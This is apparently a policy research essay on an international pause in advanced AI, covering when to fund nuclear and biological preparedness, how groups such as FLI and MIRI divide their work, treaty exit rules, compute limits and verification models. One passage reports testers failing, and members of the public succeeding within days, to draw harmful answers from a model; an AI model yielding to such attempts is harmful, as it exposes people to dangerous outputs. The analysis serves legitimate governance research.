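If the chance of a pause is below about 11 percent, most of the value of nuclear and biological work lies in the next five years. On Metaculus, 29 forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting advanced AI before 2030. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the chance of any treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 16 percent by 2030 and 25 percent by 2035. Those estimates include treaties that only monitor AI, which would not delay it.

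Stalls and slow progress add to these figures. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives a 10 percent chance that it will take more than a century. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, also leaves about a 10 percent chance that AI matching top experts at nearly all mental work will take more than 25 years, though his median is 2030. A 20 percent chance of a forty-year delay is therefore high for a treaty alone but reasonable for all causes together.

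Other changes to the example can also reverse the result. With a 20 percent chance of delay, the delay case carries at least half of the value only if AI then takes at least twenty years to arrive. If the last years before superintelligence are more than twice as dangerous as the years of a delay, the no-delay case carries most of the value. If advanced AI doesn't change nuclear and biological risks, people face forty years of them with or without a delay, so only a fifth of the value over those years depends on a delay.

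The case for preparing early is also weaker when other people will work on the problem later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety research for AI that arrives within 20 years (early AI) with research for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (late AI). He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the effort, so an extra hour achieves a tenth as much when ten times as much work goes into the problem. His colleagues' median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that late AI would receive ten times as much work, and that present work could be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, despite early AI being less likely.

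The same reasoning would shrink the delay's share in the example. If the world spends the same amount on biosecurity every year, it spends eight times as much in forty years as in five. An extra dollar then achieves an eighth as much, which cancels the longer exposure and leaves four fifths of the value in the no-delay case. This discounts the delay too heavily, because a respirator bought in the first year protects people long before the thirtieth year's money is spent. Cotton-Barratt's other model also gives the opposite result. If early work attracts more people and money, work on the late case is about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. Training biosecurity specialists may therefore be a better early investment than its direct results suggest.

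### The advocate's special reason to prepare

Pause advocates are trying to raise the probability of a delay, which most people who work on nuclear or biological risk have to take as given. If a campaign raised it from 20 to 30 percent, expected exposure would grow from 12 to 15.5 years, and any lasting cut in the hazard would be worth nearly 30 percent more. The campaign would also have made it more likely that war and pandemics are the main threats, so its leaders have some responsibility for how safe the world would be during a delay.

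Advocates who think superintelligence is almost certain to be disastrous have a further reason, because they expect that without a delay, most people saved from a pandemic would soon die with everyone else. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 95 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and safety research cuts that risk by 5 percent a year. If the value of nuclear and biological work is measured by humanity's chance of survival, the share of that value that comes from the case with a delay then rises from two thirds to 87 percent.

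### If preparing costs the campaign its victory

Campaigners can reply that this world will never exist if they spend their money on masks and the campaign fails. The survival model can be used to compare the two efforts roughly. With a 20 percent transition risk today, the same progress in safety research and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of survival is 84 percent if AI arrives in five years and about 93.5 percent if it takes forty. Making the delay one percentage point more likely therefore adds about 0.1 points to the chance of survival. An immediate and lasting 9 percent cut in background risk would add the same amount.

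For someone who starts from a 95 percent transition risk, the chances of survival are 26 and 84 percent. Preparation would have to cut background risk by about three quarters to match the benefit of raising the chance of a delay by one percentage point. So the people who think preparation is valuable mostly if there is a delay also have the strongest reason to put the campaign for a pause first.

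The campaign has a deadline too. In the example, lobbying that starts after the fifth year is too late in four cases out of five, whereas many preparations could still begin during a delay. But nobody knows how much it costs to raise the chance of a pause by one percentage point. If Trump's opposition means that another $10 million of lobbying would achieve almost nothing before he leaves office, some of that money would do more good if spent on preparation.

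A pause movement could have experienced lobbyists campaign now while donors keep some money back for a delay. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research group's rough note on reducing the risk of an AI takeover, supports a similar division. It suggests that experienced people who can act at once have more influence if AI comes soon, while funders have more if it comes around 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. Forethought also warns that putting off some work for longer timelines has drawbacks. Advocates should therefore pay early for cheap measures that would lose most of their value if delayed, such as the ban on mirror bacteria.

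### If others can do the nuclear and biological work

A campaign group with no virologists would be foolish to start a vaccine programme when established organisations could run it better. In *Nuclear safety/security*, a 2023 online discussion, the researcher Denkenberger notes that large institutions have also worked on nuclear risk since the early Cold War, but he thinks they have neglected preparations for surviving a nuclear winter.

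*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to look for such gaps. It divides defences into those that prevent a catastrophe, those that stop it from becoming global, and those that keep it from reaching everyone. Crisis hotlines belong to the first layer, respirators mostly to the second, and emergency food to the third. An advocate could ask which layer has the least funding and support an organisation already working on it.

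Pause advocates can hardly leave the treaty to others. Arms controllers and virologists can advise, but the people drafting an AI moratorium have to include rules on dangerous biological data, fast approvals for vaccine models during an outbreak, and a ban on AI chips near nuclear bases. Adding these clauses later would mean reopening a treaty that was hard to agree on. Writing them now takes a few specialists' time, which even a small campaign could manage.

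### What to do now, and what can wait

| Step | Work | Sign that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Do now | Respirators for essential workers, DNA screening laws, a ban on mirror bacteria, crisis hotlines, and nuclear and biological clauses for a draft treaty | None needed |
| Plan on paper now, then run pilots | Building codes for cleaner air, designs for vaccine factories, emergency food production | The US or Chinese government formally proposes a limit on AI training, or a costly new generation of models barely improves |
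| Leave until a delay looks likely | Vaccines for every virus family, cleaner air in most buildings, stocked refuges | Governments sign a treaty and admit inspectors, AI progress stays slow for three years, or Taiwan's chip exports stop for more than a year |

The signs in the last two rows are judgements, and a funder could reasonably choose earlier ones for cheap projects. A rise in the Metaculus forecast from 5 to 15 percent would be another reason to begin pilots, but with only 29 forecasters, it would not justify expensive construction on its own.

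Companies' pauses should not trigger anything in the table. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale research while delaying its next large training run. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained leading model to improve the next one. These steps could make AI safer, but they prolong exposure to other risks by weeks, not decades. Competition may also keep such pauses short. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* argues that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

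Individual politicians' statements are also weak signs. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If either chamber passed a bill that limited AI training, that would be much stronger evidence, and enough to begin pilots.

Funders could commit money before a pause begins. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that would restrict AI development only once serious threats appeared. Funders could similarly pledge to pay for vaccine factories if governments sign a moratorium, so that construction would not have to wait for new fundraising. The plans would need revising every few years. Ord warns against relying too much on the details of today's world, since by 2035 different leaders may be in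 power and different companies may lead in AI. If a war over Taiwan triggered the funding, funders should start with food, masks and backup power instead of vaccines.

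## How organisations combine pause advocacy with nuclear and biosecurity work

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the best-known organisation that campaigns for a pause and also works on nuclear and biological risk. It has had enough money for all three since 2021, but its public work now focuses on AI. Most other groups concentrate on halting AI, or study many risks without campaigning for a pause.

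### The Future of Life Institute

The physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues founded FLI in 2014. It became famous in March 2023 for an open letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), the institute also calls for a moratorium on superintelligence lasting at least 15 years. Over 15 years, Ord's estimates imply about a 1.4 percent risk of existential catastrophe from dangers other than AI, and the nuclear experts' forecasts imply a 4 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people. FLI's proposal therefore gives it a reason to care about these dangers as well as AI.

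FLI opposes new nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. It wants missiles taken off high alert and AI kept out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, according to its *Nuclear Weapons* page. In 2022 it offered at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war, and its *Nuclear War Research* page describes the ten projects it chose. Several address the doubts about nuclear winter. One simulates how fire would spread through a real city and how high the smoke would rise. Another improves crop models built to study warming, which may underestimate the damage from frost and waterlogged soil. Alan Robock, a co-author of the 2022 famine study, received a recommended $500,000 to extend that work with several climate and crop models instead of one, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security*.

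FLI asked applicants to study the consequences of nuclear war rather than ways to reduce them. Some projects examine how farmers could adapt, but the programme was not meant to fund crisis hotlines or emergency food factories. Better estimates of famine could still help governments decide how much to spend on both.

FLI has given awards to Matthew Meselson, who campaigned for the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and to two people who helped eradicate smallpox. On its *Biotechnology* page, FLI warns about laboratory leaks and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The page's more recent articles are mostly about AI, including one on deepfakes and one on testing AI in languages other than English.

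FLI's newer work on nuclear and biological risk also tends to involve AI. It worked with the Federation of American Scientists for 18 months on a project about AI's effects on biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced in May that the project had ended. One result was *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report based on a meeting of academic, industry and government experts.

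FLI's descriptions of itself reflect its change in priorities. In its 2022 call for nuclear research, FLI listed nuclear war, biological risk and biodiversity among its current subjects. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* now describes a mission to steer technology, "in particular advanced AI", and does not mention a nuclear or biological programme. FLI's home page menu still lists all three subjects, but the recent projects beside it concern AI.

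FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on staff, according to its *Finances* page. FLI does not divide this spending by cause, so these figures do not show how much went to nuclear or biological work. Its audited *Financial Statements* describe its grants as supporting research to keep AI beneficial. If FLI spread $3 million for nuclear research evenly over three years, each year's share would be about 2 percent of its 2025 spending.

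### Why FLI moved towards AI

Much of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin, who has since criticised its change of direction. In 2021 he gave it a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which he expected to lose its value quickly. FLI eventually sold its share for about $500 million, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. Buterin says he supported FLI because its plans covered biological, nuclear and AI risk, but that it later turned to cultural and political campaigning. He says FLI explained the change by saying that advanced AI was now much closer than in 2021 and that it had to match the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

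Buterin fears that big political campaigns could produce rules that are "both authoritarian and fragile". He prefers to fund defensive technology, and recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems. Someone who shares his worry could still want a pause, but they would have to explain how governments could enforce it without authoritarian powers.

FLI seems to have changed direction because its leaders judged that AI was more urgent. Pressure from donors does not explain the change very well. FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has no part in its decisions, and he liked the broader programme. FLI could have kept large nuclear and biological programmes and still campaigned on AI. A smaller group that promises to work on all three could easily decide that AI is more urgent after the next alarming AI model.

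### The Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit directed by Otto Barten, tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. Its mission covers every kind of existential risk, but its main treaty proposal concerns AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Governments would pause AI once their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI safety treaty paper out*).

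The observatory had already described the idea in TIME. It would not affect existing AI or narrow AI for tasks such as finding medicines. A laboratory could also build more general AI if it convinced a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year. The observatory took this figure from the safety standard for nuclear reactors.

Ord's estimates put existential risk from sources other than AI at about 0.09 percent a year, 45 times that limit. The comparison is rough, since the limit applies to each AI model and a loss of control might not end humanity. But a government that applied the limit strictly could hold AI back for decades to avoid a risk far smaller than the one people already live with. The strict limit may still make sense, because refusing a licence to an AI company is much easier than removing the danger of nuclear war. The comparison gives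 the observatory a good reason to ask what governments would do about the larger risk while AI is held back.

### Groups that chose one side

The PauseAI movement campaigns for an AI pause. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, has worked with the observatory's director, Barten, and the two co-wrote an article on AI's existential risks. ControlAI lobbies politicians for limits on superintelligence. Its director, Andrea Miotti, wrote the 2023 proposal for a worldwide cap on training compute. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into making AI safe, but now puts much of its effort into persuading the public and governments to halt AI development.

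The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, studies AI, biological, nuclear and environmental dangers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, covers the same subjects and has published research on the probability of nuclear war. Neither campaigns for a pause as an institution, though individual researchers may support one. The Cambridge centre is linked to the campaigners through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the centre and one of FLI's five directors.

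| Organisation | Position on AI | Nuclear and biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Pause on the most advanced training, and at least 15 years without superintelligence | Research grants and joint projects, now mostly linked to AI |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Pause when safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | Within its general mission |
| MIRI | Worldwide halt | Outside its main work |
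| PauseAI | Pause | Outside its main work |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Outside its main work |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Research, no pause campaign | Research on both |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Research, no pause campaign | Research on both |

MIRI concentrates on AI because it thinks that humanity would probably survive the other catastrophes but that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 magazine essay that governments should prioritise preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

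The evidence on nuclear war mostly supports the claim about survival. Even in the worst war Xia and colleagues modelled, about a billion people would still have food. The claim is weaker for engineered pathogens, which someone might design to reach almost everyone, and weaker still for mirror bacteria, which could also destroy crops and wild plants.

MIRI's argument is also about where to put effort now, while no treaty exists. If MIRI got the halt it wants, the largest remaining dangers would include those it had set aside. It could reasonably leave them to specialists, because a small team of AI researchers has little to add to vaccine design. But it would then need to know that the specialists had enough money and were planning for as long a delay as MIRI wants.

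### Whether several causes dilute the message

A politician who meets a campaigner for ten minutes may remember only one request. If the campaigner also asks for DNA screening and a Chinese crisis centre, the politician can agree to the easiest of the three and ignore the pause. This is probably the best reason for PauseAI and ControlAI to keep their campaigns narrow.

FLI's open letters offer a small test because the same organisation has sought signatures for letters about AI, nuclear weapons and several dangers together. It issued the 2024 letter with The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. The signature counts come from FLI's pages, except the last, which comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

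| Year | Subject of the letter | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | United Nations ban on nuclear weapons | 3,789 |
| 2022 | Nuclear escalation in the war in Ukraine | 998 |
| 2023 | Six-month pause on giant AI experiments | More than 30,000 |
| 2024 | Climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | 2,672 |
| 2025 | Ban on superintelligence | More than 50,000 |

The combined letter drew far fewer signatures than either letter about AI alone, but this doesn't show that adding causes drives supporters away. The two nuclear letters also had only one subject, and while the 2018 letter, which was written for scientists, drew about 1,100 more signatures than the combined one, the 2022 letter drew far fewer. AI may also have been a newer and more exciting subject in 2023 and 2025, and FLI may have publicised the AI letters more. The numbers do suggest that AI now attracts people whom nuclear weapons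 do not, which would tempt any organisation with a broad mission to talk mostly about AI.

The combined letter may have been useful in other ways. The Elders (2024) published it in seven languages and addressed it to world leaders, who may care more about who signed a letter than how many people did. The 2025 statement also had famous signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and consisted of a single demand.

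### What happened to anti-nuclear groups

Anti-nuclear campaigners faced the same choice, and their history gives some support to both sides. Peace activists founded the American group SANE in 1957 to oppose nuclear testing. After the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, much of the public lost interest, although tests continued underground. SANE turned to opposing the Vietnam War, and by 1967 its leaders were quarrelling over how closely to work with more radical groups. The new cause kept SANE active but divided people who had agreed about testing.

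Greenpeace moved away from its first cause more successfully. Its founders set out by boat in 1971 to protest against an American nuclear test in Alaska. By 1975 its members were confronting whaling ships. The organisation grew large through environmental campaigns, and when France resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific in 1995, it had ships to send. Supporters who had joined because of whaling helped pay for this campaign.

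A third approach was to unite many organisations behind one demand. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007. Its partners included religious, medical and humanitarian groups that kept their other causes but jointly called for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. This focus won the campaign its treaty, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. The campaign received the Nobel Peace Prize that year, but none of the nuclear-armed countries, whose participation it most needed, has joined the treaty.

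These are a few famous cases, and other events, including the Vietnam War and the end of the Cold War, affected all of them. SANE's story is perhaps the most worrying for pause advocates. An AI treaty could persuade donors and volunteers that the problem was over, just when someone needed to hold governments to their promises. A group that also did other work would at least still have an office and staff.

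### What nuclear funders did

The largest recent loss of nuclear security funding came in 2023, when the MacArthur Foundation closed a programme that had provided roughly half of the field's philanthropic money. Some supporters of nuclear work worry that AI has taken its donors, but MacArthur decided to leave before ChatGPT made AI a popular cause. Longview, which advises large donors, cites two estimates of MacArthur's share: 54 percent of $51.9 million in 2018, and 45 percent of $81 million. These imply that nuclear groups lost between $28 million and $36 million a year.

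New funders have not obviously filled the gap. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications in its first round. It awarded $5.4 million, about 8 percent of what the promising proposals requested, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. A pause group that wants to help with nuclear risk may therefore do more good by funding work that experts have already planned than by hiring its own experts.

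AI is also changing what nuclear funders pay for. In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave seven organisations grants of $300,000 to $500,000 each, $3.2 million in total, to study how new technologies, including AI, affect the danger of nuclear war (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2025). Such grants help nuclear specialists gain expertise in AI that a treaty would need. But if more of a small budget goes to AI-related subjects, less is left for others, such as emergency food.

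Donors sometimes want a group to work on more than one cause. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier given FLI $1,186,000 for AI research, hoped that a new grant would show how well FLI could work on other subjects. It described a nuclear weapons campaign among FLI's plans for 2016. FLI now has unusual freedom to choose its causes because 99 percent of its 2025 revenue came from one donor. Its accounts show $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. Most pause groups have no such supporter and have to ask people who donated to stop AI to fund respirators as well.

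### What a broader group could still do well

The clearest gain from working on several risks is a wider range of contacts. The Federation of American Scientists has spent eighty years among arms treaty negotiators, and the Future of Life Institute knows AI researchers and the officials who regulate AI. If governments started to negotiate an AI treaty, they would need people who understood both chips and nuclear inspections. A joint project can introduce the two organisations' contacts to each other without either organisation learning the other's subject from scratch.

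A pause group can gain credibility by knowing about other dangers. Critics ask how the world would deal with pandemics and nuclear war without advanced AI, and a campaigner who can answer in detail is more convincing than one who changes the subject. Campaigners already cite these dangers to show how serious AI risk is, so it would be odd if they had nothing else to say about them. For example, in its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

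A long plateau in AI progress would be hardest on groups that work only on AI. Their donors might decide that the danger had passed, and their staff would look for other jobs. If a breakthrough then restarted progress in, say, 2047, few experienced campaigners would be left to respond. A group that also had respected nuclear or biological programmes could survive the plateau and keep a few AI specialists on staff.

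FLI already has the staff and procedures to give away large sums, which would be an unusual asset if an AI moratorium succeeded. Its grants in 2025 totalled $26.7 million, close to what MacArthur spent on nuclear security in 2018. If FLI moved all of that money to nuclear work, it could nearly replace MacArthur's funding by itself. It would need expert advisers to spend the money well, and some of the money should probably keep supporting the moratorium.

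Organisations can also get some of these benefits by staying separate. FLI's executive director sits on the boards of seven related non-profits, and FLI shares staff and other costs with some of them. A pause campaign could similarly set up a sister organisation for nuclear and biological work, with its own name, donors and experts. The campaign would still have one demand, and nobody would have to choose between a pandemic meeting and a vote on AI. The two organisations would need a written agreement about money, though, or the sister organisation might lose its budget whenever AI was in the news.

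Even this is probably too much for a group with only a few staff. Such a group could instead have one person keep in regular touch with nuclear and biosecurity organisations and ask them to check any treaty text the group publishes.

### Plans for after a successful pause

The best-known pause proposals describe what would happen to AI in much more detail than what would happen to everything else. FLI's *Our Position on AI* describes a world that uses AI built for particular problems, such as curing diseases and producing clean energy. FLI would keep a moratorium on superintelligence until developers could offer strong safety guarantees and people around the world had taken part in the decision. The statement names AI-enabled biological and nuclear catastrophes as dangers, but it does not set out how governments should reduce the risk of nuclear war or pandemics during the moratorium.

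The observatory's conditional treaty would let people keep today's AI and build new narrow systems. MIRI's draft has the most detail on daily administration, with rules on chips, inspections and which models people may train. It sets out how to keep AI halted, but not how to reduce the dangers that remain. These proposals are only part of what pause campaigners have written, and a group could have a good plan for other risks without putting it in a treaty.

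FLI could produce a fuller plan fairly easily, because it has already published many parts of one. Its nuclear positions include taking missiles off high alert and keeping AI out of launch decisions, and its grants have paid for research on famine. It could combine these with the 15-year moratorium, add measures against engineered pandemics, and say which organisations would do the work and what it would cost. A government considering the moratorium could then assess it together with the plans for other risks.

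## Ending a delay, and keeping it through a catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute wants at least 15 years without superintelligence, but a treaty with that minimum still has to settle who decides what happens afterward. Without a rule, officials may keep the halt going long after developers could have built advanced AI safely, because whoever lifts it will be blamed for any disaster that follows, while voters will hardly notice the cures they never got. Or one government may lose patience and leave the treaty, and its rivals will race to catch up.

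An exit rule makes both outcomes less likely. It also makes the treaty easier to sign, because governments can see how the restrictions would end, and it lets safety researchers know what they have to demonstrate. In theory, people should proceed once the transition risk is low enough compared with the background risk. But nobody can measure either risk directly, so the rule has to use evidence that rival governments can check.

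### What could end a moratorium

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Some have a fixed term, but the treaties mainly set out how one dissatisfied country may leave. An AI treaty would therefore need a new feature, relaxation conditions, which state when its limits may be loosened or lifted. Finke imagines governments raising a compute limit in steps instead of abolishing it all at once.

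He judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance. The first is accuracy: a condition must track the real danger even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. The second is sovereignty, because a government with too little freedom may cheat. The third is verifiability, so that everyone can tell when the condition holds, and the fourth is precedent in earlier treaties. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The table gives his grades.

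| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Low or medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
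| Conditions agreed later | – | High | – | Medium |

A treaty with no provision for ending it can normally be ended only if every party consents, so one country could keep it in force indefinitely. A fixed term is easy to check, but its end date isn't tied to safety, and developers could spend the last years preparing to race. The decision to end the halt could instead depend on the number of incidents with existing AI, but that number is weak evidence about stronger models, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage a few incidents.

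Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, and someone has to judge it. Governments could appoint a council of experts, but it is hard to know what to ask them. If the experts estimate the chance of human extinction, a government that worries more about unemployment, or is more willing to gamble, may reject the answer. Asking whether researchers have passed a particular test is simpler but can miss the danger. Finke describes testers who spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model in ten test cases. None succeeded in all ten, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty's limits had depended on the first result, they would have been relaxed too early.

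Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions that leaders might combine for ending the halt in the MIRI draft, including years of successes in safety research, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Together these would be reassuring, but a country that wanted the halt to last forever could refuse to join the project.

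Finke recommends agreeing on the conditions after the treaty begins. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on them in that time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a leading data centre. Finke would drop the right to leave early if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building leading AI.

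This plan gives governments time to learn how a halt affects safety research, but it makes a long delay unlikely. Even if they could repeat the two-year extension, they would have to agree 18 times to reach forty years. With a 95 percent chance of agreement each time, the treaty would have a 40 percent chance of lasting that long. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous should prefer the opposite default, in which the limits stay until both the United States and China agree to relax them, with a compulsory review every five years. But either country could then block relaxation indefinitely, which might drive the other to leave the treaty.

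### Whether other dangers should be a reason to resume

Suppose that by 2047, twenty years into the treaty, safety research has cut the transition risk from 20 to 7.4 percent, as it would in the basic timing model with progress of 5 percent a year. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, governments should wait another 26 years. If cheap engineered pathogens have permanently raised background risk to 0.5 percent a year, governments should resume AI development at once. They would have to keep waiting if the treaty's terms didn't take other dangers into account.

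The argument for ending a delay to address another danger works only if that danger is lasting and advanced AI would reduce it. A nuclear crisis is a poor reason to resume development, because it may be over in days, and a sudden race for superintelligence could give a frightened government a reason to strike first. A steady spread of the ability to make deadly pathogens is a better reason, though AI might speed up the attackers more than the defenders.

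Governments could also use such a condition as a pretext. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences let either side leave over extraordinary events that jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States left in 2002, and President Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. That concern may have been sincere, but his government also wanted to build the defences, and it alone decided whether its reasons met the condition. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise that withdrawal. A government that wanted to resume AI development could even help create an excuse by neglecting vaccines or building more warheads.

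A pause would be safer if rising nuclear or biological danger triggered a joint review instead of giving each country a right to leave. One panel could estimate the danger every year by the same method. Estimates from different groups can vary a hundredfold, so the trigger should be a change in this panel's own figure, perhaps a tripling that lasts two years. A government that wanted to resume AI development would then have to explain which AI system would reduce the danger, how soon, and why vaccines, arms control or an exemption for narrow AI would not be enough. The ordinary safety conditions would still apply. Countries would jointly supervise any new training, so none could gain a lead by raising the alarm.

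Before signing this rule, governments could test it against past emergencies, checking that it would not have permitted a race in October 1962, when the danger was extreme but soon receded. They could also pay teams to write the most convincing false cases for resuming, mix these with honest ones, and see how often the panel accepts a false one. If the panel can't tell them apart, governments should leave the condition out.

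### Why a compute limit weakens

Better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute even while governments were still debating when to loosen it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a developer who obeyed the same limit could achieve results that would have taken about 59,000 (3^10) times as much compute with the original algorithms.

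| Years into the treaty | Effective compute of a 10^22 FLOP run, which needs no notice | Effective compute of a 10^24 FLOP run, the largest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^28 |

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At this rate, a laboratory could match them in 2037 with a run too small to report. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty or in a chip shortage.

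Governments could try to keep up by cutting the limit threefold every year. After ten years it would be 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 chip running at half speed can perform in under ten hours. Governments would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

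That is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. It would stop work on better ways to train general-purpose models and on spreading training across many small sites. This would also hinder some safety research, because people who study how training shapes a model's behaviour may discover how to train it more efficiently.

Even a fairly successful research ban would only slow the erosion. If algorithms still improved by 20 percent a year, effective compute would grow sixfold in ten years and nearly 1,500-fold in forty. A long-lasting treaty therefore needs a way to tighten its limits as well as relax them. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

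### How long cooperation might last

Chips also accumulate during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop building stronger AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rival secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which would still be paused. If it restarted after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have 16 times as much computing power.

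Inspectors have to find a secret project within that time, so that the leader can restart before losing its position. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile if monitoring would produce discoveries at a monthly rate of at least

ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w,

where w is the catch-up time in months. Monitoring costs each country 27 times this rate. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 a month. The required rate reaches that maximum when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth.

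The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |

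Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. The model covers only cheating that starts within the first 31.8 months of the planned 36-month pause, because a country that started later would not catch up before the scheduled restart.

These dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last, because Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, without evidence. His model is more useful for showing that the date depends most on the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring, since a treaty can influence both. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China cap the yearly production of AI chips. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling and his deadline would disappear, though secret improvements in algorithms could bring it back.

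The monitoring in the example is also weaker than it sounds, because at the minimum level a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That much monitoring may deter a government that weighs gains and losses as Gan assumes, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks a single success could end humanity.

The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan also runs his model with the much higher risks of the scenario behind it, in which a race from the start causes a catastrophe 80 percent of the time. For about the first six months, until safety research has made a race less dangerous, the leader would rather stay paused than race in response to cheating. Cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that regard racing as close to suicide therefore need another way to deter cheating.

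### A pandemic in the twelfth year

Suppose that in 2039 a new virus spreads around the world, killing 5 percent of the people it infects, and governments close their borders. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every large chip cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but those flights may no longer be running. Covid stopped New START's inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. The International Atomic Energy Agency kept its inspectors travelling that year, partly by chartering planes.

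The draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot determine, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that the chips stay off. In a pandemic, this rule could shut down models that hospitals and vaccine designers need. Illness and closed ports would probably also cut chip production, making spare parts scarce. But computing power would then grow more slowly, giving inspectors more time to catch anyone who cheats.

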